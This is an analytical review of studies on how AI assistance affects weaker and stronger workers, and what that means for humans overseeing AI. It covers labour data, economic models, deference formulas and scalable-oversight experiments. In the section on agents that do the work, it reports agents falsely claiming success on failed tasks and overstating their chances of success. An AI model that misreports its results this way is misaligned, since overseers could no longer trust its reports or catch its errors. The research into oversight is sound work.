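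The measure of this competence is weak because students rated their own knowledge of how to interact with language models, and their ratings may partly reflect confidence or enthusiasm for AI. The exam was also about language models, so students who knew how to use them may have had an advantage that the test of prior knowledge didn't detect. A trial that measured prompting and checking directly, on an unrelated subject, would be more convincing.

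*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) examines how people with different levels of expertise check an AI's work. Twenty professionals had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, with help from an AI agent that could write and run code. The data did not record who had left. Without guidance, the agent invented a label from some of the variables and then used the same variables to predict it, so the resulting accuracy of 90% or more was meaningless.

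Eleven of the 20 participants submitted work with this flaw. Those who delegated more to the agent finished more of the task but were more likely to submit invalid work. Those with more data science expertise tended to split the problem up and examine the agent's output, but they finished less. With only 20 participants, the study can only suggest a pattern. Still, it shows why the amount of work completed is a poor measure of AI assistance when the worker is supposed to catch mistakes.

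A much larger dataset shows a similar pattern. *Who the Agent Rewards* summarises Anthropic's June 2026 analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. Users who appeared to be novices reached verified success in about 15% of sessions, compared with 28 to 33% for intermediate and expert users. We can't tell from these figures who gained most, because they don't show how the same people would have done without the agent. They suggest expertise still affects results when an agent does most of the work, although much of the benefit of expertise seems to come from reaching an intermediate level.

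Relying on AI may also keep novices from learning the skills they need to check it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Imas reports that participants who handed most of the work to the AI scored below 40% on a later quiz, while those who asked for explanations or checked the output learned about as much as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the tool, so the more diligent ones might have learned more anyway.

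### Why firms can hire fewer juniors when AI helps juniors most

Recent American data suggest that employers want fewer inexperienced workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, although we might expect them to want more if AI helps these workers most. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks language models could affect. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the rest.

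Young workers' employment in exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The change came mostly from reduced hiring and was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers lost ground in jobs that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while employment of experienced workers grew in jobs that depend on knowledge gained through practice.

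Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compared firms instead of occupations, using the résumés of 65 million American workers. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. Junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms from early 2023 and was about 9% lower after six quarters. Senior employment showed no break from its earlier trend. Tasks that AI could do also became less common in adopters' advertisements for junior jobs. ProMarket describes a similar slowdown in hiring of young workers in Sweden.

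These studies do not establish that AI caused the decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller gap than their payroll data. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites an analysis of one such survey that found no systematic difference in employment between more and less exposed occupations. The decline that Hosseini and Lichtinger found also began surprisingly soon after ChatGPT's release. They suggest that firms may have stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over. If firms expected too much of AI, the decline could be temporary.

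Even if AI did cause the decline, this would not contradict the trials. Lichtinger explains in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that the trials give everyone the same task and let AI help with it. In a real firm, junior and senior staff do different tasks, and the firm may hand some of those tasks entirely to AI. For example, a first-year lawyer drafts memos while a partner advises clients, and AI is better at drafting memos than at advising clients.

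Suppose AI takes over half of the junior work at a firm, speeds up the other half by 30%, and speeds up senior work by 10%. A trial on the remaining junior work would show that AI helps juniors a lot. But to produce the same output, the firm would need only 0.5/1.3, or 38%, of its original junior hours and 1/1.1, or 91%, of its original senior hours. Output would have to grow to about 2.6 times its original level for the firm to need as many junior hours as before.

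Juniors could recover some of this work by taking on tasks that used to require a senior colleague. Hosseini and Lichtinger's model allows for this, but they found little sign of it in job advertisements. Freelance markets may be more open to people without established careers. According to UX Tigers, an analysis of 2.26 million contracts on the platform Upwork found that credentials and reputation now matter less in hiring.

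The trials are a better guide than the hiring data to which overseers improve most with AI help, because in the trials, as in oversight, people of different skill do the same task. The hiring data raise a separate concern about where skilled overseers will come from. People usually learn to judge difficult work by first doing simpler versions of it, and firms appear to be cutting the jobs that involve this simpler work.

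### Taking over a good draft or having to check it

The main results of the most recent meta-analyses are averages over all workers, so they do not settle when AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger workers. *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity* estimates an average productivity gain of 17% across many kinds of work. For programming, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combines 23 studies and finds a moderate average productivity gain of 0.33 standard deviations, with smaller effects in companies than in controlled experiments.

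One possible explanation is task complexity. *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (An, 2025) proposes that AI narrows gaps between workers on routine tasks and widens them on complex ones. The paper's own evidence is informal observation of 10 to 20 colleagues, and the Argentine trial is a counterexample because diagnosing a business problem from several sources is not a routine task.

How much AI helps workers of different skill may depend on whether they had to choose the problem or check the answer, or only had to use a good draft. Dang and Nguyen make a similar distinction with the term "judgement burden", which means the expertise and effort people need to tell usable AI output from unusable output. Weak performers have less of this expertise, so they should gain most when someone else has already checked the output.

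| Setting | What people had to do with the AI's output | Who gained more |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Use or ignore suggested replies | Weaker agents |
| Business problem in Argentina | Turn AI help into a written reply | Less educated participants |
| Businesses in Kenya | Decide which advice to act on | Stronger owners |
| Debating competition | Choose arguments and adapt them live | Stronger debaters |
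| Self-study in Texas | Ask good questions and check the answers | Students who rated their AI skills highly, whatever their grades |

Dang and Nguyen tested their idea in a first-year economics course in London. In 2024–25, students received AI-generated podcasts, questions and study guides for the second half of the course, after a tutor had checked and corrected them. They received none for the first half, and the previous year's students received none for either half. The researchers calculated how much marks changed between the two years in each half of the course, then compared the two changes.

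Access to the materials was associated with an average gain of 2.34 marks out of 50. About three-quarters of that gain came from the bottom fifth of students by mark, which implies that they gained almost 9 marks on average. The overall average gain weakens when the researchers leave out the lowest marks from the earlier year. A more robust result is that the share of students below the 60% grade boundary was 24.7 percentage points lower than expected.

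This result fits the idea that weaker people gain most from output that someone has checked, but does not test it directly. No group received the same materials unchecked, so extra study material of any kind might have had the same effect. Students may also have spent less time revising the first half of the course because the second half had better materials.

In customer support, too, the system did some of the checking. Eastwood reports that the assistant made suggestions only when it was sufficiently confident. Agents still had to decide whether to use them, and followed them 38% of the time, but many poor suggestions had already been filtered out. The Kenyan owners had no such filter and could not easily tell whether advice was good until they had tried it.

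Checking also mattered for the Boston consultants. On a task outside GPT-4's abilities, those who used it were 19% less likely to reach a correct answer, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On*. We can't tell from this average whether the effect was larger for the weaker consultants.

The evidence from software development is mixed. Programmers have to check an AI's code before they can rely on it, so we would expect experienced ones to gain more. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* cites three field experiments with 4,867 developers in which an AI assistant increased the number of completed tasks by 26% on average, and less experienced developers gained more. It also cites data on more than 160,000 developers in which the gains were concentrated among experienced ones.

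The difference may come from who uses the tools, and how, when nobody directs them. Imas argues that controlled studies help everyone start using AI, often with training and a well-defined task, whereas in ordinary workplaces people with more skill or higher pay tend to use it more. In one study of 500 firms, only about half of the engineers were using AI coding tools 18 months after their employer bought the tools. The sorting question doesn't cover this difference in uptake, because it concerns only people who are already using the AI.

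In a British experiment, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2023, *No Great Equalizer*) encouraged about half of 1,041 adults to use ChatGPT on three short tasks and told the rest not to. ChatGPT improved the average answer on all three tasks, by between 0.41 and 0.92 standard deviations. It usually narrowed differences in performance within occupations, but it did not narrow those between education levels, and younger people gained more than older ones.

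According to the Argentine researchers, AI did not narrow education gaps in the British experiment because there were none to narrow, as people with more schooling did no better than others when working without AI. The age difference is harder to explain. ChatGPT made scores more even, relative to their average, when people improved an email or answered questions about a text, but less even when they assessed two opposing arguments about a universal basic income. This does fit the sorting, because assessing arguments is the closest of the three tasks to judging.

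However, weaker performers can gain more than stronger ones even when they have to judge the AI's output. They did in Caplin and colleagues' age-guessing experiment, probably because the AI was so much better than most of them that even accepting its answers uncritically would have helped. Whether a weak performer gains therefore depends on how good the AI's answers are compared with their own, as well as on how well they can check the AI's answers.

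The levelling trials are most relevant to overseers when the assistant's verdicts are more reliable than the overseer's own. The Kenyan experiment is probably a closer comparison when the overseer has to sort the assistant's good advice from its bad advice.

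## Why it matters whether the AI advises or does the work

In the trials where weaker workers gained most, AI usually gave advice and a person did the work. In oversight, an AI often does the work and a person checks it. In one economic model, this difference determines who benefits.

### Knowledge hierarchies

Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, asked how a firm should organise knowledge when it is hard to match problems with people who can solve them. In his model, workers learn to solve the common, easy problems and pass the rest to specialists. On a software help desk, for example, junior staff reset passwords, and an engineer handles only the faults they cannot fix. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2005), in *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy*, found that such hierarchies narrow wage gaps among workers but widen income gaps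 among the most skilled.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) adds AI to this kind of model. Each job contains one problem, whose difficulty is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A person with knowledge *z* can solve every problem easier than *z*, so *z* is the share of problems they can solve alone. Workers who get stuck can ask a "solver". Each question takes a fraction *h* of the solver's working time, whether or not the solver knows the answer. A worker with knowledge *z* gets stuck on a share 1 − *z* of problems, so one solver can serve *n* = 1/(*h*(1 − *z*)) such workers.

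The most knowledgeable people become solvers because they can then apply what they know to many workers' problems. A worker's extra knowledge is worth less because it mainly saves some of the solver's time.

In Ide and Talamàs's model, AI that can only advise benefits the least knowledgeable people most, whereas autonomous AI, which can do jobs as well as answer questions, mainly benefits the most knowledgeable. The model assumes that all AI agents have the same knowledge and that computing power is plentiful, so human time limits how much people and AI can do together.

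### A simplified example

The full model includes wages and competition between firms, but we can see the main idea without them. Suppose the AI has knowledge *a* = 0.6 and each question takes a tenth of a person's working day (*h* = 0.1).

If an AI with knowledge *a* is an adviser and asking it takes no time or effort, a person with knowledge *z* can solve a share max(*z*, *a*) of problems. Their gain is *a* − *z* if they know less than the AI, and zero otherwise.

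If the AI does the jobs and passes on the problems it cannot solve, one person can serve *n* = 1/(0.1 × 0.4) = 25 AI workers. The AI workers solve 15 of their 25 problems and pass on the other 10. A person who knows more than the AI solves the problems with difficulty between 0.6 and *z*, which brings the total solved to 25*z*.

| Person's knowledge | Share solved with an AI adviser | Gain from the adviser | Problems solved with 25 AI workers | Added by the person |
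|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 20 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 22.5 | 7.5 |

People with knowledge below 0.6 add nothing to the AI workers' output, because the AI has already solved every problem they could have solved. Above 0.6, an extra 0.1 of knowledge adds 2.5 solved problems a day, compared with 0.1 problems a day for someone working alone.

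### Basic and advanced AI

In the full model, the effect on pay also depends on how the AI's knowledge compares with people's. Ide and Talamàs call an autonomous AI basic if it has the knowledge of a pre-AI worker, and advanced if it has the knowledge of a pre-AI solver. The table shows the model's wages when human knowledge is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each question takes half of a solver's time. Under these assumptions, people with knowledge below about 0.76 were workers before AI. A wage of 1 equals the value of one solved problem.

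| Type of AI | Wage of the least knowledgeable person | Wage of the most knowledgeable person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Autonomous, *a* = 0.425 (basic) | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Autonomous, *a* = 0.85 (advanced) | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| Advisory, *a* = 0.425 | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Advisory, *a* = 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.24 |

Basic autonomous AI can hurt the least knowledgeable people because the best problem solvers switch to supervising AI workers, and former workers are promoted to help the people who remain. In this example, the least knowledgeable person used to get help from someone who could solve 76% of problems, but now gets it from someone who can solve only 53%. They keep a slightly larger share of what they produce, but not enough to make up for the worse help. If a basic AI is good enough, the larger share outweighs the worse help, and they gain.

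Advanced autonomous AI raises pay for the least knowledgeable people, because they can ask the AI for help, and for the most knowledgeable, because they supervise AI workers. People with the same knowledge as the AI always lose because they compete with it directly. In an earlier draft, Ide and Talamàs (2024) also found that basic AI makes firms smaller and less productive, while advanced AI makes them larger and more productive.

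Advisory AI has a stronger levelling effect than autonomous AI. If AI can only advise, some computing power goes unused, so the price of computing power falls to zero. Everyone who relies on the AI for help then earns *a*, regardless of how much they knew before. But total output is lower than with autonomous AI because of the unused computing power.

Ide and Talamàs argue that their model reconciles the experiments in which AI helped weaker workers most with signs that firms are using AI in place of junior staff. Their evidence for the predicted reorganisation of work is mostly anecdotal. In one survey, for example, lawyers reported that automating document review let juniors spend more time on complex work. According to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, more experienced developers accept coding agents' work more often. This could mean they get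 better work from the agents, but acceptance rates alone do not show whether they were right to accept it.

### When the AI does the work and also advises its checker

An overseer may deal with both kinds of AI at once, as when one AI writes a change to a program, another reviews it, and a person decides whether to accept it. The model seems to imply that strong overseers gain from the AI that writes the code and weak overseers from the AI that reviews it. But the model relies on three assumptions that often fail in oversight: that workers know when they have failed, that people can recognise a correct solution, and that a human solver knows more than the AI workers they help.

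In *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs (2026) state that agents in their model know whether they can solve a problem. Real AI agents are much less reliable at judging this. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 difficult programming tasks to agents based on three models from late 2025. Another agent based on the same model then inspected each solution, without running any tests, and estimated the chance that it was correct.

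| Model | Average estimated chance of success | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) also found that every model tested was overconfident about its own success, although most could predict it better than chance. On multi-step tasks, several leading models became more overconfident as they went along.

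An agent may also report success when it has failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied simulated customer service tasks in which a database recorded whether the agent had done what the customer asked. When agents failed, they claimed success in 45% of airline tasks and 47% of retail tasks, but in only 3% of telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. This suggests that independent checks discourage false reports, but telecom was the only setting with such checks, and its tasks may differ in other ways.

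If an AI does not report its failures, the overseer has to check everything. Suppose that checking an answer takes a tenth of a day, as long as answering a question did in the simplified example. One person can then oversee 10 AI workers instead of 25. Four of their 10 answers are wrong, and a person with knowledge 0.9 can correct three of them, compared with solving 7.5 problems a day if the AI passed on only its failures. Extra skill still helps, but by less than it would if the AI reported its failures.

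This also reduces the benefit of a more reliable AI. If the AI's knowledge rises to 0.9, one person could serve 100 AI workers that report every failure, but could still check only 10 answers a day from workers that do not. Relying on the AI's own reports saves time but lets through the mistakes it doesn't report. Suppose an AI with knowledge 0.6 reports half of its failures. One person can then serve 50 AI workers, but 10 of their 50 answers will be wrong and unchecked, however skilled the person is.

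*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) models a firm as a knowledge hierarchy in which the AI makes mistakes that look like correct work. Junior staff must therefore check everything the AI does, and they can only check work they understand. Firms hire fewer but more knowledgeable juniors when the AI takes over junior tasks, but can hire less knowledgeable ones when it helps juniors do those tasks themselves.

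Checking also has to take less time than the AI saves. In one of the paper's numerical examples, checking a task takes 50% of the time needed to do it by hand, and redoing a failed one takes 80%. For tasks that the firm's juniors already understand, using the AI therefore saves labour only if it fails less than 62.5% of the time (0.5/0.8).

The adviser in the simplified example raises a person's knowledge to max(*z*, *a*) only if the person can tell when its advice is right. This is easy in many jobs, where the advice visibly works or fails, but an overseer may have no such test. Suppose people can recognise correct solutions to problems up to 1.5 times as hard as the hardest they can solve, and ignore advice on anything harder. With the same adviser (*a* = 0.6), a person with knowledge 0.2 can use advice on problems up to difficulty 0.3, and so gains only 0.1 instead of 0.4. A person with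 knowledge 0.4 gains 0.2, and one with 0.5 gains 0.1. The largest gain now goes to people in the middle, who know enough to recognise good advice but still have something to learn from it. The factor of 1.5 is invented, but weak overseers will gain less whenever their ability to recognise good answers is limited by what they know.

AI judges can have trouble recognising correct work too. Advani asked five models to judge whether customer service agents had completed their tasks. Even with the full task specification, no judge scored a genuine success above a false one more than 65% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The judges tended to treat confident closing messages as evidence of success. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies scored 83% on tasks it had not seen. An overseer who takes advice from an AI judge could therefore be misled by the same confident wording.

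The remaining assumption, that the human solver knows more than the AI, is less demanding when problems require more than one kind of knowledge. If knowledge is measured on a single scale, a person below the AI's level has nothing to add. In *The Turing Valley*, problems have two dimensions, and the AI can be stronger than people in one but weaker in the other. A legal question, for example, might require both knowledge of case law and an understanding of the client's business.

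Suppose the AI's knowledge is 0.9 in the first dimension, case law, and 0.4 in the second, understanding of the business, while the person's is 0.5 and 0.6. If the two difficulties are independent, the AI can solve 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of problems alone and the person can solve 30%. The person can solve 16% of the problems the AI can't. If they can combine the AI's knowledge of case law with the person's understanding of the business, they can solve 28% of those problems. A person who is weaker overall can therefore be a useful overseer, especially if they can contribute part of an answer. This advantage disappears if the AI catches up with the person in the second dimension, which is a problem for overseeing systems much stronger than the overseer.

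An adviser must also have knowledge that the AI worker lacks. In the earlier example, a person checks 10 answers a day, four of them wrong. If overseers can recognise good advice, an adviser with knowledge of 0.6, the same as the AI worker's, raises every weaker overseer to 0.6, but they still cannot correct any of the worker's mistakes. An adviser with knowledge of 0.8 lets them correct two of the four. An overseer with knowledge of 0.9 corrects three with or without the adviser, so better advice narrows the gap between overseers.

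A copy of the same model may be able to find some mistakes if it is told to look for bugs instead of being asked whether a solution is correct. When Kaddour and colleagues asked reviewing agents whether a solution was correct, the agents rated a working solution above a failed one only 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model. Telling them to look for bugs raised this rate from 55% to 64% for Claude and from 51% to 57% for Gemini, but did not help GPT. The test had only 100 tasks, and neither improvement was statistically significant.

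## How an assisted overseer's accuracy is made up

Most people with AI help rely partly on the AI and partly on their own judgement, so their accuracy could rise because they judge better or because they copy a good source. We can tell these apart by looking at what happens when the overseer and the AI disagree.

### Splitting the gain

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether a contract is valid. The overseer forms a view, which is right with probability *s*, their unaided skill. They then see the AI's answer, which is right with probability *q*, and decide whether to change their mind. Suppose for now that the overseer's errors are independent of the AI's, so the overseer is no more likely to be wrong when the AI is wrong.

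If both are right or both are wrong, they agree, and the overseer has no reason to change their mind. Help can therefore change the verdict in only two cases:

- The overseer is wrong and the AI is right, which happens on a share (1 − *s*) × *q* of questions. The overseer yields to the AI with probability *fc*, and each time they do, they gain a right verdict.
- The overseer is right and the AI is wrong, which happens on a share *s* × (1 − *q*). The overseer yields with probability *fw*, and each time they do, they lose a right verdict.

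The assistance gain is the difference between the two:

gain = (1 − *s*) × *q* × *fc* − *s* × (1 − *q*) × *fw*

If the overseer always defers, *fc* and *fw* are both 1, and the gain simplifies to *q* − *s*. With an AI that is right 85% of the time, someone who is 55% accurate alone gains 30 percentage points, and someone who is 80% accurate gains 5. The weakest overseers gain the most simply because they start lowest, since no one is judging the AI's answers. Someone who is more accurate than the AI loses accuracy by deferring to it.

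People rarely defer completely. In the example below, the AI is again right 85% of the time. The novice defers to it on most disagreements, while the expert is more selective.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone (*s*) | 55% | 80% |
| Yields when the AI is right (*fc*) | 95% | 80% |
| Yields when the AI is wrong (*fw*) | 75% | 40% |
| Right verdicts gained | 36 points | 14 points |
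| Right verdicts lost | 6 points | 5 points |
| Assistance gain | 30 points | 9 points |
| Accuracy with help | 85% | 89% |
| Catch rate alone | 55% | 80% |
| Catch rate with help | 14% | 48% |

The accuracy gap between the two overseers shrinks from 25 points to less than 4, which is a clear case of levelling on that measure. But both now catch far fewer of the AI's mistakes, and the novice catches hardly any.

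### What happens to the AI's mistakes

The catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the overseer rejects. Without help, an overseer rejects a wrong answer whenever their own view is right, so their catch rate is *s*. With help, they must also stick to that view, so the rate falls to *s* × (1 − *fw*).

Suppose the AI gives 1,000 answers, of which 150 are wrong. Without seeing the AI's view, the novice would reject about 83 of the wrong answers, but also 383 of the 850 right ones. After seeing it, the novice rejects 21 wrong answers and 19 right ones. The expert rejects 120 wrong answers and 170 right ones without the AI's view, and 72 wrong and 34 right with it. Nearly all of the improvement in accuracy comes from approving right answers the overseer would otherwise have rejected.

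That improvement has some value, since rejecting good work is wasteful. But the developer already has the AI's answers and pays for the check to remove the wrong ones. Without a check, 15% of the answers the developer uses would be wrong. Among the answers the novice approves, 12.6% are wrong when the novice judges alone and 13.5% when the novice has help. For the expert, help raises the share from 4.2% to 8.7%.

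An overseer who rejects everything will catch every mistake, so a high catch rate isn't enough either. Elasky and colleagues therefore score their judges on right answers as well as wrong ones.

These figures are too optimistic because they assume independent errors. Questions that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too. Xu and colleagues tested people and GPT-5-mini and found that the AI was wrong and the pooled human vote was right on only 8.9% of questions. Given how accurate each was overall, independent errors would have produced about 15.5%. By a rough calculation, the human vote was right on about 29% of the questions the AI got wrong, compared with 50% of all questions.

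Suppose the novice in the example is still 55% accurate overall, but only 30% accurate on questions that the AI gets wrong. The accuracy gain falls only from 30 points to 29, but the catch rate with help halves to 7.5%. A study that reports only accuracy would show almost none of this drop.

### Deference, automation bias and confirmation bias

Deference means accepting the AI's answer without checking it. This can be sensible, for example when the AI is known to be reliable and time is short. Automation bias is a tendency to assume a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is a more general tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Someone with automation bias may do better if persuaded to check more, but confirmation bias is harder to fix because it affects the checking itself.

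*Confirmation bias*, by Gabriel Recchia and colleagues, reports two experiments on these tendencies. In one, 192 people recruited online each answered four yes-or-no style questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, before and after talking to a chatbot. They knew the chatbot was usually but not always right. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the chatbot's initial answers.

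Participants moved towards the chatbot's answer whether or not it was right. On average, the odds they gave to its answer rose about 4.5-fold when it was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong. They therefore had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but wrong answers still persuaded them.

Each participant faced one question on which the chatbot's initial answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 (37.5%) got that question right. For 20 of them, the chatbot had switched to the right answer during the conversation. Another 40, about a fifth of all participants, exposed the mistake through skilful questioning. They got the chatbot to contradict itself, or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would probably not work against a model that was consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

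The other experiment gave people more time and better resources. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, including among participants who earned a $15 bonus for each right answer. Half of the participants also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to research, but these did not improve accuracy, and the two groups finished at 73% and 74%.

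The rise in confidence does not prove that confirmation bias was responsible, because a question GPT-4 got wrong might also have misleading evidence online. Ten more people who answered the questions using only the web were 73% accurate, so GPT-4's answers seem to have neither helped nor harmed accuracy on average.

But their scores were much more spread out. Two of the ten scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers. Two others scored 50% and 58%, lower than almost all of them. The standard deviation was 12 points without GPT-4's answers and 4 points among people who had the answers but no research suggestions. If those people had judged each question independently with 74% accuracy, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 6 points. The lower figure suggests that they were mostly making the same mistakes, as we would expect if they were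 following GPT-4.

This fits the formula's prediction that, when overseers defer to the AI, weak ones rise to its level of accuracy and strong ones fall to it. But ten people are too few to establish this pattern, especially since the researchers did not assign them at random.

### When people know things that the AI does not

An earlier experiment, run in 2022 by Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic, found a much larger benefit. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* describes the experiment, which was the first test of the sandwiching design. Participants answered multiple-choice exam questions on specialist subjects, or questions about a 5,000-word story they had five minutes to read. They could consult an unreliable chatbot however they liked.

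| Task | Person alone | Chatbot alone, best method | Person with chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 57.2% | 65.6% | 75.4% |
| Story questions | 48.6% | 66.9% | 76.8% |

People using the chatbot scored higher than the chatbot alone and higher than they did without it. Bowman and colleagues did not conclude that this method would be good enough to oversee more capable systems. Participants sometimes accepted false claims that the chatbot stated confidently, and they learned the right answer after each question, which real overseers usually cannot do.

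Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that participants were less likely to get an exam question right if they had exchanged more than one message with the chatbot. The same pattern appeared in a replication. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered by themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the chatbot when they did not. Hard questions would also lead to longer conversations, so the pattern alone does not confirm this explanation.

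A rough calculation supports their explanation. Suppose participants either know the answer to an exam question or guess among the four options. To score 57.2% alone, they must know about 43% of the answers. Suppose they then keep those answers and copy the chatbot on everything else. The chatbot was also right 57.2% of the time when the researchers asked it the questions directly. If it does equally well on the questions that participants don't know, they will score about 76%, which is almost exactly their actual score with the chatbot. They could have achieved this without evaluating any of the chatbot's arguments, as long as they knew when they were guessing.

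The same calculation predicts 72% on the story questions, somewhat below the actual 76.8%. Participants could ask the chatbot for a quotation and check it against the story, so they could judge its evidence instead of just copying its answer. Recchia and colleagues found no link between longer conversations and mistakes on this task.

The experiment provides little evidence about strong overseers because Bowman and colleagues excluded the best of the five participants on each task. Working alone, those two people scored 84% and 89%, while the other four scored 78% and 86% with the chatbot's help and a pooled vote. The researchers excluded them because sandwiching needs participants who lack something that the model can provide, and they acknowledge that this makes it harder to see cases where help does nothing. Each person answered only 100 questions, so the two best scores probably included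 some luck.

### Do skilled people resist bad advice better?

In the more recent experiment, Xu and colleagues separated questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. On 122 questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, participants saw its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%.

Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right. It rose by only 5.3 points on those the AI got wrong, and that gain was not statistically significant. About two-thirds of the total gain came from the 38% of questions that the AI got right. The AI's second suggestion was sometimes right when its first was wrong, which could also raise accuracy, but participants tended to focus on the first. The participants were all lay people, and Xu and colleagues note that experts might have done quite differently.

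Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online, who had no relevant experience, to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Participants judged some items alone and others with a verdict from GPT-4. The researchers arranged for the verdicts to be right 80% of the time. The table shows the results when participants saw the verdict without an explanation.

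| | Tutors alone | Tutors with AI | Novices alone | Novices with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy overall | 69.6% | 70.3% | 71.4% | 74.2% |
| Accuracy where the AI was right | 74.9% | 79.4% | 77.7% | 86.6% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong (catch rate) | 48.4% | 34.0% | 46.4% | 24.5% |

Novices followed the AI more, so they gained more accuracy and lost more of their ability to catch its mistakes. When working alone, both groups did much worse on items that the AI got wrong, which confirms that human and AI errors are not independent.

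If we assume that people changed their minds only towards the AI, we can use these figures to estimate how often each group gave in when they disagreed with it. Tutors gave in about 18% of the time when the AI was right and 30% when it was wrong. Novices gave in about 40% and 47% of the time, respectively. These estimates are rough because they come from a few items per person, but we see no sign in them that either group gave in more readily to good advice than to bad.

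The tutors were no better at the task than the novices when working alone, so this study is mainly evidence about willingness to defer among people of similar skill. Novices were significantly more accurate overall, but the difference between the groups' gains from AI was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that AI helped novices more.

Adding a written explanation made both groups more likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Participants took longer to decide, and their accuracy did not improve significantly.

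Larger differences in professional skill do not guarantee a clear pattern either. In Yu and colleagues' study of 140 radiologists, years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools all failed to predict who gained from AI help. Unaided skill also failed to predict this once the researchers measured it on separate cases. Radiologists who were more accurate alone generally remained more accurate with AI.

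The AI's accuracy on a case mattered more. Radiologists estimated the probability of each abnormality on a scale from 0 to 100. Compared with their estimates without AI, their estimates with AI were 0.68 points closer to the truth when the AI was within 20 points of it, and 16.8 points further away when the AI was off by more than 80. The AI rarely made such large errors, but this result shows that professional training does not reliably protect people from a badly wrong AI.

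Across all tasks, the average benefit from AI was less than 0.1 points, so there was little overall gain for weaker or stronger radiologists. Other medical research has found larger gains, often among less experienced readers. According to *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, trainees and non-specialists generally improved most, narrowing but not closing the gap with experts. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* describes a study of 18 readers in which those with less than five years' experience became about as good at finding lung nodules as those with ten or more.

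This pattern may be real, but the evidence is limited. Many of the cancer studies had only one reader at a given level of experience. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* reports that AI raised the share of lung nodules found by 17.4 percentage points for junior readers and 11 for senior ones, but warns against comparing the two gains. The senior figure comes from a single study, and researchers defined "junior" differently.

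The share of nodules found is also a different measure from the catch rate in oversight, because a reader who accepts every warning from a good detector will find more nodules without getting better at noticing when the detector is wrong.

### When following the AI is the right choice

A patient wants a correct diagnosis and has little reason to care whether it came from the doctor or the AI. If the AI is more reliable, a doctor who overrules it will often make the diagnosis worse. In the tutoring study, both groups would have scored 80% by copying the AI, but the tutors scored nearly 10 points lower because they sometimes departed from its answers.

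The formula can be rearranged to show when a person improves on the AI's own accuracy:

improvement over the AI = *s* × (1 − *q*) × (1 − *fw*) − (1 − *s*) × *q* × (1 − *fc*)

The term before the minus sign is the share of questions on which the person rightly overrules the AI, and the term after it is the share on which the person wrongly overrules it. In the earlier example, the expert adds about 4 points to the AI's 85%, and the novice adds almost nothing.

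The benefit of overruling shrinks as the AI improves. Suppose its accuracy rises to 95% while the two overseers behave as before. The expert now rightly overrules it on 2.4% of questions and wrongly on 3.8%, for an accuracy of about 93.6%. The novice scores almost exactly the same, so both would be more accurate if they copied the AI.

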